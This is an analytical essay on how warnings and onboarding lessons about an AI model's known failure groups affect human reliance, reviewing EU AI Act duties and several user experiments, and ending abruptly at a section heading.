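The law requires developers of some systems to disclose certain weaknesses. Under the European Union's AI Act, the *provider* of a "high-risk" system, usually its developer, must give instructions for use to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must state the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also give, "when appropriate", the system's performance on specific persons or groups of persons it is intended for. Older patients would come under this provision on groups. A provider that knows smudged scans reduce accuracy would have to disclose them as a circumstance.

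*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Neither article sets an error rate at which disclosure becomes compulsory, requires a warning with each case, or requires the provider to show that telling people about a weakness improves their decisions.

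These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

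## Showing a warning with the case at hand

A clerk who reads in a manual that the model is error-prone on handwritten receipts may have forgotten the warning by the time one comes up. Software that can recognise cases in the failure group can show the warning on screen with each one. The clerk then doesn't have to remember the group or work out whether a receipt belongs to it, but still has to decide what to do about the model's answer.

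Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the most direct test of this kind of warning in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person one of three tasks. Each task had two failure groups, which the researchers chose because models do badly on such inputs or, in the bird task, because the species look alike.

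| Task | Possible answers | First failure group (AI 40% accurate) | Second failure group (AI 20% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review genuine or fake? | 2 | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| What does this satellite image show? | 10 | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Which species is this bird? | 10 | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

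In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer to every case, and a third saw the AI's answers with a warning on every case from the two failure groups. Each warning was a single sentence, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". After the researchers excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check, about 23 remained in each condition.

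The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix the number of errors. Each person judged 30 cases. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and the AI was right on 19 of them. Five came from each of the two failure groups, and the AI was right on two in the first group and one in the second. It was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73.3%, but the researchers told everyone who saw its answers that it was 90% accurate. They wanted an AI that seemed worth using, and including enough cases to make the 90% true would have made the task too long.

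These conditions favour warnings. The two groups contained seven of the AI's eight errors (88% coverage), whereas the one group that passed Stringham and colleagues' cutoff for GPT-4o covered 11%. The AI was also wrong more often than right in both groups, with error ratios of 1.5 and 4. The unwarned participants had only the inflated 90% figure to guide them.

### Results by group

The table lists the significant differences in accuracy between the three conditions.

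| Task | 20 cases without a warning | First failure group | Second failure group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Both AI conditions beat no AI | None | None |
| Satellite images | Both AI conditions beat no AI | None | None |
| Birds | Both AI conditions beat no AI | None | No AI and AI with warnings both beat AI without warnings |

Warned participants did better than unwarned ones in only one of the six failure groups, the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two woodpecker species apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse, presumably because they accepted wrong answers they would have avoided alone. The warnings removed this loss.

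The result for wrens was different, but it's hard to know why. The warning about them was milder, because the AI was 40% accurate on wrens and 20% on woodpeckers, and the wrens may also have been harder to tell apart.

On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants noticed and fixed the AI's errors without prompting, so there was little over-reliance for the warnings to correct.

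The experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. With about 23 people per condition and five cases per group, two conditions would need to differ by about 16 percentage points to reach significance if accuracy was near 50%. The five groups with no significant difference are therefore weak evidence that warnings do nothing.

### Comparing warned and unwarned users

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that warnings led to significantly higher accuracy in two of the three tasks, reviews and birds. But in both, the only significant overall difference was between people with warnings and people with no AI, and that difference includes everything people gained from the AI's answers, which can be a lot. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual reasoning puzzles were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time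 with an AI's answer. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference.

An employer who already uses a model needs to know whether warned users do better than unwarned ones. That difference wasn't significant overall in any of the three tasks, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of its size. On reviews, warned participants were about 14 points more accurate than people without the AI (interval 6 to 22). Half the interval's width is 8 points, so a gap had to exceed about 8 points to be significant. Neither the gap between no AI and unwarned AI nor the gap between unwarned and warned AI was that large. Since the two gaps add up to 14 points, each must be between about 6 and 8.

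So the warnings may have helped people judge about two more reviews in 30 correctly. That gap would be close to the usual threshold for significance without the correction for multiple comparisons. By the same reasoning, the advantage of warned over unwarned users on birds could be anywhere from 0 to 8 points.

Later accounts can make the experiment sound more conclusive than it was. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to false statements from AI systems, credits it with improving error verification and appropriate reliance "across three domains". However, the statistics show a clear benefit over unwarned AI use for only one pair of woodpeckers, and a possible benefit for reviews.

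### Cases without a warning

Cabrera and colleagues also report an unexpected effect: participants who were given warnings seemed to rely more on the AI in the 20 cases without a warning. This would be helpful, since the AI was right on 19 of those cases. The researchers describe this effect as more consistent than the one on the failure groups.

The evidence for it is weaker than that description suggests. On the unwarned reviews, the AI's answers raised accuracy by about 13.5 points over no AI, and the answers with warnings raised it by about 20.5. The difference is 7 points, with an interval from roughly −3.5 to 17.5. On satellite images, the same difference is about 1 point. For birds, the researchers report only that the difference wasn't significant.

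The 7 points amount to 1.4 of the 20 unwarned reviews, out of a total advantage of about two reviews in 30. If they are real, more than half of the benefit of the review warnings probably came from cases without a warning.

Participants may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI's advice was safe to follow. Someone who has seen warnings on a third of the cases may reasonably infer that the rest are safer. This explanation is simpler than the one Cabrera and colleagues suggest, which is that an AI seems more reliable when its errors fall into predictable groups, and that people then trust it more. Their questionnaire doesn't support that account. Warned and unwarned participants gave similar ratings for trust in the AI, its helpfulness and their likelihood of using it again, although nearly all the ratings were favourable, which leaves little room for a difference.

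### What the review warnings made possible

The review task had two possible answers, and the AI was wrong more than half the time in both failure groups. A participant could therefore have reversed every answer that carried a warning and accepted all the others. This would have given three correct answers in the first group, four in the second and 19 among the unwarned reviews.

| Review task | Correct out of 30 |
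|---|---|
| No AI | about 17 |
| AI without warnings | about 19 |
| AI with warnings | about 21 |
| Accepting every AI answer | 22 |
| Reversing every warned answer and accepting the rest | 26 |

The first three rows are estimates based on the 56% accuracy of people working alone and the gaps calculated above. Even with warnings, participants did slightly worse than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

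Cabrera and colleagues think these warnings weren't actionable enough, so participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. The warning was logically sufficient, because if the AI is right 20% of the time and there are only two answers, the other answer is right 80% of the time. But people have to make that inference themselves, and they may take "20% accurate" as advice to look harder at the review, which doesn't help much in a task where people working alone are right 56% of the time.

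A rough calculation supports this. If people working alone were also right on 56% of the 20 unwarned reviews, then warned participants got about 15 of those right. That leaves about 6 of the 10 reviews with warnings, which is about what they would have scored by judging those 10 unaided. The calculation also suggests that most of the shortfall came from the unwarned reviews. The rule gets 19 of those right, so participants lost about four there by overriding correct answers and only about one on the warned reviews.

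Warned participants began the review task at about the same accuracy as unwarned ones and improved by about 0.6 points per review, or 18 points over the session. Cabrera and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned when to override the AI. Unwarned participants did not improve significantly, but the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and don't report a test of whether the two rates of learning differed.

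A more direct warning would state the conclusion, for example "For reviews like this one, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time." The experiment didn't include such a warning, though Mozannar and colleagues did test recommendations to ignore the AI, in combination with onboarding. This kind of warning would suit only groups where the AI is wrong more than half the time, so it wouldn't suit the clerk's handwritten receipts.

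### What a warning should contain

Cabrera and colleagues set out three rules for writing warnings:

- **Actionable.** The warning should help the user decide whether to override the model and, if so, what to answer instead.
- **Simple.** It should be short and easy to interpret and remember. Earlier experiments had found that people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to describe, and that more detail about a model can make people worse at spotting its mistakes.
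- **Significant.** Warnings should cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people who see alerts constantly begin to ignore them.

The researchers drew these rules from previous work and used them to design their warnings. They didn't compare warnings that followed the rules with warnings that broke them, so the closest comparison is between tasks. For tasks with ten possible answers, they give the example "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". A bare accuracy figure would leave the user with nine other species to choose from, while a warning that names the confused pair leaves one, which should raise the fix rate. The woodpecker result fits this reasoning, but the warnings made no significant difference for the wrens or either satellite group, which were also confusable pairs. Naming the confused pair is therefore at most part of what a warning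 needs.

The rules are harder to follow when a model is usually right within the group. The warning "The model is 60% accurate on handwriting" is simple and covers nearly half of the model's errors, but it doesn't help the clerk decide which answers to reject. If the employer knows that most of these errors come from the model reading a 1 as a 7, the warning could be "Check the total. On handwritten receipts, the model often reads 1 as 7." The clerk can then look for evidence that separates the wrong answers from the right ones, whereas the accuracy figure can only make the clerk more suspicious of every answer.

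Some evidence supports pointing users to the doubtful part of an answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early language model. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with them down. In a second experiment, some participants saw colour highlighting on figures in which the model had low confidence. On a comparison the tool tended to get wrong, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and between 53% and 58% with it. Accuracy on routine comparisons stayed about the same.

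This effect is much larger than any overall gain in the review or bird tasks. However, it comes from one difficult comparison, and the highlighting reflected the model's confidence in a particular figure rather than its record on a failure group. Car buyers can also look up a doubtful figure again, while someone judging a hotel review has nothing to check the review against.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general reminders that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment they describe, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. They think information about where a system tends to fail is more promising, but consider the evidence limited. A disclaimer may still affect people's confidence in their decisions. Of the measures compared in *To Rely or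 Not to Rely?* (2024), a disclaimer was the only one with which people gained significantly less confidence from a language model's advice when they over-relied on it than when they relied on it appropriately. However, people who feel less sure of a wrong answer can still give it.

### Showing the model's accuracy on similar cases

Few studies have directly tested warnings about failure groups. As recently as April 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* listed telling participants about a tool's error patterns as a possible follow-up experiment. In one direct test, *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a real model and showed its accuracy on similar cases beside each answer.

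The 272 participants, recruited online in the United States, used a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and weekly working hours, to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every case whether they had been right. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was 80% accurate on test data, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was also right on 32 of the 40.

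The researchers found groups by training a separate decision tree to predict whether the random forest would be right. A decision tree sorts people using a series of questions, so each endpoint holds a group of similar people. The display showed the random forest's accuracy for the relevant group next to its overall accuracy, for example "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" beside 80%. A group figure below 80% worked as a warning, and one above 80% as a reassurance. Participants didn't see a description of the group or a reason for the figure.

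The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the random forest was right, so it was a poor guide to the model's errors. The researchers also built misleading figures into the experiment. Of the eight cases the AI got wrong, four had a figure below 80% and four had one above.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after being told that it is 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
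| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

As in the earlier experiment, the only significant differences were from people who had no AI. Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than that group, which the researchers collected separately instead of assigning people to it at random. People who also saw the figure for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw the AI's answer alone, but that difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. They also scored no higher than people who saw the model's ordinary confidence score, which takes less work to produce.

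The results are more informative when split by whether the AI was right. Behzad and colleagues published statistical models of how often people accepted the AI's answer. For a participant of average age with a typical practice score, these models imply roughly the following acceptance rates.

| Share of AI answers accepted | AI's answer alone | With accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 93% | 97% |
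| AI wrong, figure below 80% | 63% | 48% |
| AI wrong, figure above 80% | 84% | 91% |

All three changes are significant. (The percentages are approximate, and imply an average score of about 83% for the last group in the previous table, slightly above its actual 81.5%.) When the figure was low, people caught about half of the errors instead of just over a third. When it was misleadingly high, they caught fewer errors than people who saw no figure. Across all the wrong answers, acceptance fell only from about 74% to 70%, which isn't significant.

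That small net change depends on the researchers' choice to split the figures evenly between informative and misleading ones. A system that gave low figures to most of its errors would probably help users catch more of them. The researchers don't separate correct answers with low figures from those with high ones, so readers can't tell how many correct answers people rejected because of a low figure. Other experiments have measured such rejections.

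Telling people only that the AI was 80% accurate raised their odds of accepting a correct answer by about 32% and a wrong one by about 33%, although the second change wasn't statistically significant. People seem to have become more willing to accept any answer, without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

The displays did not change how people rated the AI in either experiment, so a satisfaction survey is unlikely to reveal whether a warning works. In both experiments, much of the benefit seems to have come from people keeping more of the AI's correct answers. In the income task, the fall in the loss rate from about 7% to 3% accounts for around 3 points of accuracy, while the change in the catch rate accounts for less than 1. The income task gives better evidence for the all-clear effect than the review task, because its rise in acceptance of correct answers was highly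 significant.

The income task also shows the danger of a missing warning being taken as an all-clear. The earlier experiment couldn't show this because only one of its 20 unwarned cases was an error. Suppose the employer warns the clerk about handwriting but not about smudged printed receipts, on which the model gets 20 of 40 claims wrong. The clerk may accept those claims more readily than before the warnings were introduced, because they carry no warning. The fewer of the model's errors the warnings cover, the more errors will reach the clerk with this apparent all-clear.

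## Teaching failure groups before people use the model

An employer can show a warning beside each handwritten receipt only if its software can detect handwriting and the employer controls the clerk's screen. Otherwise, the clerk has to learn in advance that the model is unreliable on handwritten receipts. *Onboarding* is training that users receive before they work with a model, here about where the model is reliable and where it isn't. The clerk then has to remember the failure group and recognise it without an on-screen warning.

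### A lesson step by step

Mozannar and colleagues, whose IntegrAI algorithm finds groups where people should use or ignore a model's answer, also designed lessons to teach those groups. Users first try a few cases alone. They then read a "human-AI card", a short summary of the model's training data, output and accuracy, with people's accuracy for comparison. After that, there is one lesson for each group:

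1. The user decides a case from the group, with the AI's answer on display and a button for adopting it.
2. The user learns whether their own answer was right and whether the AI's was.
3. The user learns that the case belongs to a larger group. The screen shows a description of the group, the accuracy of the AI and of people on it, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and a gallery of other cases.
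4. After the last lesson, the user repeats every lesson in which they gave a wrong answer.

The software picks each lesson's opening case at random from those where the group's recommendation holds. A clerk learning to ignore the model on handwriting would therefore never begin with a receipt that the model reads correctly and people misread. The clerk may then assume that the advice is always right. The accuracy figures and the gallery can correct that impression, but only if the clerk studies them.

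The card also has a weakness. In the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues gave the model's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photographs with none. Users can't apply these figures directly, because they are still trying to decide whether the photograph contains a traffic light. The card would have been more useful if it had shown how often each of the model's answers was wrong. About half of the photographs contained a traffic light, and the model was 78% accurate overall, which implies that its "no" answers were wrong about one time in four and its "yes" answers about one time in six.

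### An earlier version, in which users wrote the rules

The lessons are based on a format that Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested on questions about Wikipedia passages in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. In that format, too, users first tried a case and got feedback. They then saw two contrasting cases that marked the limits of the group and a list of its most typical words. They also had to write a rule for when to trust the AI.

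The researchers made the groups very clear by sorting the questions into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and simulating an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people took nine lessons and then answered 15 test questions, seven of which the AI could answer correctly. For each question, they could give their own answer or use the AI's without seeing it. Their written rules stayed on screen.

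Only 25 of the 50 worked out the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" when the group was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

The taught group averaged 58.2 on a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. An untaught group averaged 57.6, but its members could see the AI's answers, so the two groups differed in more than the lessons. In the taught group, people who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. This gap doesn't prove that knowing the rules helped, since attentive people probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly.

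People with the right rules made little use of them when handing questions to the AI. The AI alone scored 46.7 on the test, so it would be expected to score about the same on questions handed over at random. It scored 53.4 ± 6.7 on the questions these participants handed over. Following the rules perfectly would have given a score near 100 on the topics the lessons covered. So it isn't enough for users to know a correct rule and have it in front of them.

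### Traffic lights

In the 2023 version, the researchers supplied the descriptions instead of asking users to write them, and used real models instead of a simulated one. They ran two experiments with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the first, participants judged whether each of 20 blurred photographs contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Each condition had about 50 participants, some of whom did the task under two conditions.

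| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after shortened lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

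Everyone read the human-AI card, so comparing people with and without lessons measures what the lessons added to the card. On traffic lights, the lessons added 5.4 percentage points, which was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who took the lessons also did better than the AI alone, which is uncommon in such experiments. They took 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 7.8 seconds for people without lessons.

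Mozannar and colleagues don't report separate results for photographs that the AI got right and wrong, so we can't tell whether the lessons helped users catch errors or keep correct answers. The AI was wrong on 21% of the photographs. If the whole gain came from catching errors, the share of errors that users caught rose by about 26 percentage points. If it all came from keeping correct answers, the share of correct answers that users discarded fell by about 7 points, and the lessons did not reduce over-reliance. Both may have improved, or users may have caught fewer errors than before but kept enough additional correct answers to make up for it.

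The data on how often people used the AI don't show whether they kept more correct advice after lessons. People pressed the button to adopt its answer on 25.5% of photographs after lessons and 16.5% without them, but the instructions told them not to press it if they had reached the same answer without the AI's help, so the figures leave out much of the agreement. For people who had both lessons and recommendations, the reported figure is 66.5%, while every other condition is between 16% and 26%. Both published versions of the paper give this number without comment. It could be a real effect or a mistake, so it is safer not to rely on it.

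It is also uncertain whether people learned about the groups at all. Each lesson had them practice on a blurred photograph and gave them feedback, and this practice alone may have made them better at spotting traffic lights. The shortened lessons help to check this because they kept the practice and feedback but left out the descriptions. They also used groups from DOMINO, the older discovery method. Accuracy after the shortened lessons was 80.4%, 3.2 points higher than with no lessons.

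The gains from the full and shortened lessons differ by 2.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference (about 1.9). Practice and feedback could therefore account for more than half of the full lessons' gain. The researchers suggest that the full lessons worked because of what IntegrAI had found, and note that the smaller gain from the shortened lessons wasn't significant, but the relevant comparison is between the two versions.

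Another reason to doubt that people relied on the descriptions is that several were too broad to help most people decide which photographs called for caution. One of the ten groups consisted of city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which could describe almost any photograph in the set. Several others combined day and night, or streets and highways.

### Exam questions

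The seven lessons on exam questions made no measurable difference. Accuracy was 75.0% without them and 74.4% after them. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +4 percentage points, so the lessons may still have a modest benefit.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people were 20 points less accurate than the AI on these questions, so they often had no better answer. The second is GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations, though the two versions of the paper describe their role differently. In the conference version, they say the explanations were convincing, which would make errors harder to catch. In the longer version, they note that many explanations expressed uncertainty, so users already had a warning and the lessons had less to add. Both accounts may be true of different questions, but the experiment didn't test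 either.

The recommendations did worse than the lessons. When a case fell into one of the groups, the screen showed the group's description and advice to rely on the AI or ignore it. For people who had taken no lessons, this advice lowered accuracy on exam questions from 75.0% to 69.8% and added about six seconds per question. The drop in accuracy would be significant as a single comparison but isn't after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.101). On the traffic light task, the same kind of advice raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, also not significantly (p = 0.206).

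If both effects are real, the difference in people's own ability could plausibly explain them. People were about as good as the AI at spotting traffic lights, so they lost little by ignoring it. The wording may also have contributed. One recommendation for the exam questions was to ignore the AI on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which gives users almost no idea why the AI might be wrong on the question at hand.

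### Measuring whether people can predict errors

Stringham and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the lessons on exam questions should be judged by whether users can predict when the AI will be wrong, not by team accuracy. A user might learn exactly where the AI fails and still follow it because they have no better answer.

The exam questions and group descriptions came from the 2023 experiment. Twenty participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They did not answer the questions or see the AI's answers. They then took the lessons and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved, and the average improvement was large compared with the variation between people (p = 0.0009, Cohen's d = 0.88).

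This suggests that the lessons taught people something, but there are several other possible explanations. Nobody judged the questions twice without lessons in between, so part of the improvement could come from seeing them a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and people who know the researchers may try harder than ordinary workers would. Stringham and colleagues had first tried paid online workers, but trusted only two of the six in their final pilot to have understood the task. However, participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it (20 points against 11), so the benefit wasn't limited to specialists.

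The scoring may also have inflated the gain. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to these was the third option, that no lesson applied. Nobody could have known this before the lessons, and the score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. It isn't clear whether the main result includes them. If they made up five of the 20 questions and counted fully, they would have added about 16 points to the average gain, which was between 11 and 20 points. Most of the measured improvement would then come from people learning what the third option meant.

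### Predicting an error and correcting it

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that users make better decisions. In the earlier example, clerks working alone could correct only 4 of the model's 20 errors on smudged receipts. If a lesson taught a clerk to recognise every smudged receipt, it would succeed by Stringham and colleagues' measure, but at least 16 of the 20 errors would remain, and the clerk might also override some of the model's 20 correct answers.

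*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives a recent estimate of how large this gap can be, though its experiment didn't involve onboarding. In one condition, participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers to each question. When the AI was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion, and only 28.9% of those who rejected it gave the right answer. Even if a lesson had persuaded everyone to reject the wrong suggestions, and the newly persuaded had done as well as those who already rejected them, more than 70% of the AI's errors would still have led to a wrong final answer.

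Predicting the AI's errors also differs from correcting them because a user who knows that the AI often fails on some kind of question still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Stringham and colleagues describe turning each group into a simple guideline, such as not using the AI for linear equations in one variable. In a group that barely meets their cutoff, a user who follows the guideline discards two correct answers for every wrong one, and benefits only if they can solve more than two thirds of such problems alone. In the 2023 experiment, people working alone averaged 52.8% on the exam questions.

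The measure still helps show where a lesson fails. If users can't predict the AI's errors after a lesson, they haven't learned the group, and the lesson needs work. If they can predict the errors but accuracy doesn't improve, the likely problem is that they can't produce better answers or don't act on what they know. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help someone who knows they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task without it.

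### Matching a case to a description

In Stringham and colleagues' study, the lessons helped people predict the AI's errors on some subjects but made them much worse at it on others, a serious problem that the averages don't show.

| Share of correct predictions | Before lessons | After lessons | Did a description name the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | Yes |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | Yes |
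| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | Yes |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% | No |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | No |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | No |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | No |

Predictions improved on ten subjects, all named in the descriptions except business ethics, and got worse on four subjects that the descriptions didn't name. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the descriptions too broadly. One lesson was that the AI usually succeeds on questions related to sociology. Participants probably applied this to moral scenarios, which also concern how people behave. They expected the AI to fail on moral scenarios in 16 judgements before the lessons and in only 3 afterwards. Another lesson was that the AI tends to fail on mathematics and quantitative calculation, which participants seem to have extended to machine learning and statistics.

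Someone who mistakenly trusts the AI on moral scenarios would accept more wrong answers, while someone who mistakenly distrusts it on machine learning would reject more correct ones. Both mistakes are examples of spillover, so a lesson about where the AI does well can do as much damage as a warning if people apply it too widely.

The moral-scenarios result comes from only about 25 judgements in each round, and the machine-learning result from fewer. The results for machine learning and statistics may also have a different explanation. Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included five subjects on which GPT-3.5-turbo did significantly worse than average, and the order of their list suggests that machine learning and statistics were among them. If so, participants who expected failure were right about the subject and lost points because the AI happened to answer those particular questions correctly.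 The problem would then be that the lesson encouraged people to expect failure every time in a group where the AI still gets many questions right, rather than a poor match between question and description.

In their 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues model mathematically how people extend a lesson to new cases. They assume that a learner remembers each teaching case, the advice that went with it, and a threshold for how similar a new case must be before the advice applies. For each new case, the learner uses every lesson whose threshold the case passes and gives more weight to the more similar ones. If no lesson applies, the learner relies on habit. The developer chooses the teaching cases, but each learner sets the thresholds, and nobody else can see them. For example, someone with a low threshold for the sociology lesson will apply it to moral scenarios.

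The researchers used this account to simulate learners who were better than the AI but accepted its answers too readily. Without lessons, the simulated learners' accuracy was 16.7 points below the best possible, and 30 teaching cases reduced the gap to 6.4 points. Adding random error to the learners' thresholds left a gap of 9.7 points, which removed about a third of the benefit. Choosing the teaching cases without knowing which questions the learners could answer alone left a gap of 13.5 points, which removed about two thirds. These numbers varied considerably between runs, and real people may not learn this way. Still, the results suggest that a developer should find out what users can do unaided before spending much effort on wording.

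The experiment on exam questions supports the same conclusion. In the conditions with recommendations, the software assigned each question to a group, so users had no matching to do. Accuracy was still no better than with the AI's answers alone. Better matching won't make a lesson effective if its groups are vague or its users can't answer the questions.

### What to change in the lessons

The most obvious change is to teach what lies outside a group as well as inside it. A lesson on sociology could include a question about a moral scenario and explain that the AI's good record on sociology doesn't extend to it. The two contrasting cases in the 2021 format served a similar purpose, but half the participants still failed to work out the right rules, so it is probably better to state the rule as well as show such cases. For the clerk, a useful borderline case would be a printed restaurant bill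 with a handwritten tip. The employer should measure the model's accuracy on such bills and then tell the clerk whether to treat them as handwritten.

Users also need practice with cases that no lesson covers. After training, Stringham and colleagues' participants still failed to recognise more than a third of these cases. A lesson about handwriting could include some printed receipts, with an instruction to keep treating them as before. Without that instruction, the clerk has to guess whether the lesson applies to printed receipts.

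Within a group, the examples should reflect how often the model is right. If it reads 60% of handwritten receipts correctly, six of every ten handwritten practice receipts should be ones it got right. The clerk would see that handwriting is a reason to check the answer, not to reject it, and would get some practice telling good answers from bad ones. The clerk can't learn this from a single opening case that always supports the advice.

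The practice should also include correcting the model's errors. If its usual mistake is to read a 1 as a 7, the clerk can practice on several receipts with that mistake and enter the right amount for each. The employer can then record how often the clerk notices an error and how often the correction is right, and drop any lesson that leaves the clerk still unable to correct the errors.

These changes are reasonable inferences from the failures, but none of these experiments tested them. An employer who tries them should test clerks again some weeks later, because the final test in all four experiments came right after the lessons, when the descriptions were still fresh. A clerk who sees a handwritten receipt only once a fortnight may have forgotten the lesson by the time the next receipt arrives.

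## When a warning makes users reject correct answers

A warning can lead users to reject correct answers both inside and outside the failure group. In the earlier example, the clerk discarded 12 correct answers on handwritten receipts, which were inside the group, and 20 on printed ones, which were outside it. Catching errors inside the group means losing some correct answers there, but there is little justification for losing them outside it.

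Measures that make people more careful in general are likely to cause both losses. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Blanchard and colleagues had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate quantities from images with a language model's advice. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to accept.

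### Why users reject too much

Within a known failure group, a user may treat "often wrong" as "always wrong". The clerk hears that the model is unreliable on handwriting and stops looking at its answers for handwritten text, although six in ten are correct. The participants who had a lesson about mathematics and then expected GPT-3.5-turbo to fail on every statistics question may have made this mistake.

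Some interfaces let users block an AI's errors only by blocking its correct answers too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had two AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could buzz in and answer for it. A team could mute an agent for the rest of the game, but not for only one kind of question. In one game, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

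The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Of the mutings, 73% came after the best moment and 18% before it. But the early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average in a 20-question game, so a team that gave up on an agent early lost about half a game of useful answers.

Users may also overrate their own ability. A clerk might be right on 50% of handwritten claims but believe the figure is 80%. If a model is right on 60%, the clerk will decide the claims without it and get ten more wrong in every hundred than the model would have.

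The tournament offers some evidence of this. On bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of both agents and then gave a final one. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from an agent in 3.9% of 998 cases. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of 666 cases. These cases outnumber the 1,440 bonus answers in the dataset, so the rates are approximate. Teams failed to adopt an agent's correct answer in 16.9% of the 178 cases where they were confident of their wrong answer, but in only 1.1% of the 820 where they were unsure.

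The 1.7% understates how easily these players could be misled, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one agent agreed with the team's correct answer. In the 62 cases where neither agent agreed, teams gave up the correct answer 12.9% of the time. Nobody had warned the teams about particular weaknesses, so the tournament shows how confidence affects the use of advice but not how a warning would.

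When users reject correct answers outside the group, the simplest explanation is that they apply the warning too broadly, as when people extended a lesson about mathematics to machine learning. A warning may also lower the clerk's opinion of the whole model. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that low-reliability aids can lead people to reject more advice. Someone who hears only about a model's weakness may conclude that the model is unreliable overall.

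Seeing errors early could make this worse through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a first impression. If a model misreads the first several receipts a clerk sees it process, later successes may not raise the clerk's opinion of it as much as they should.

### When people examine a model's faults first

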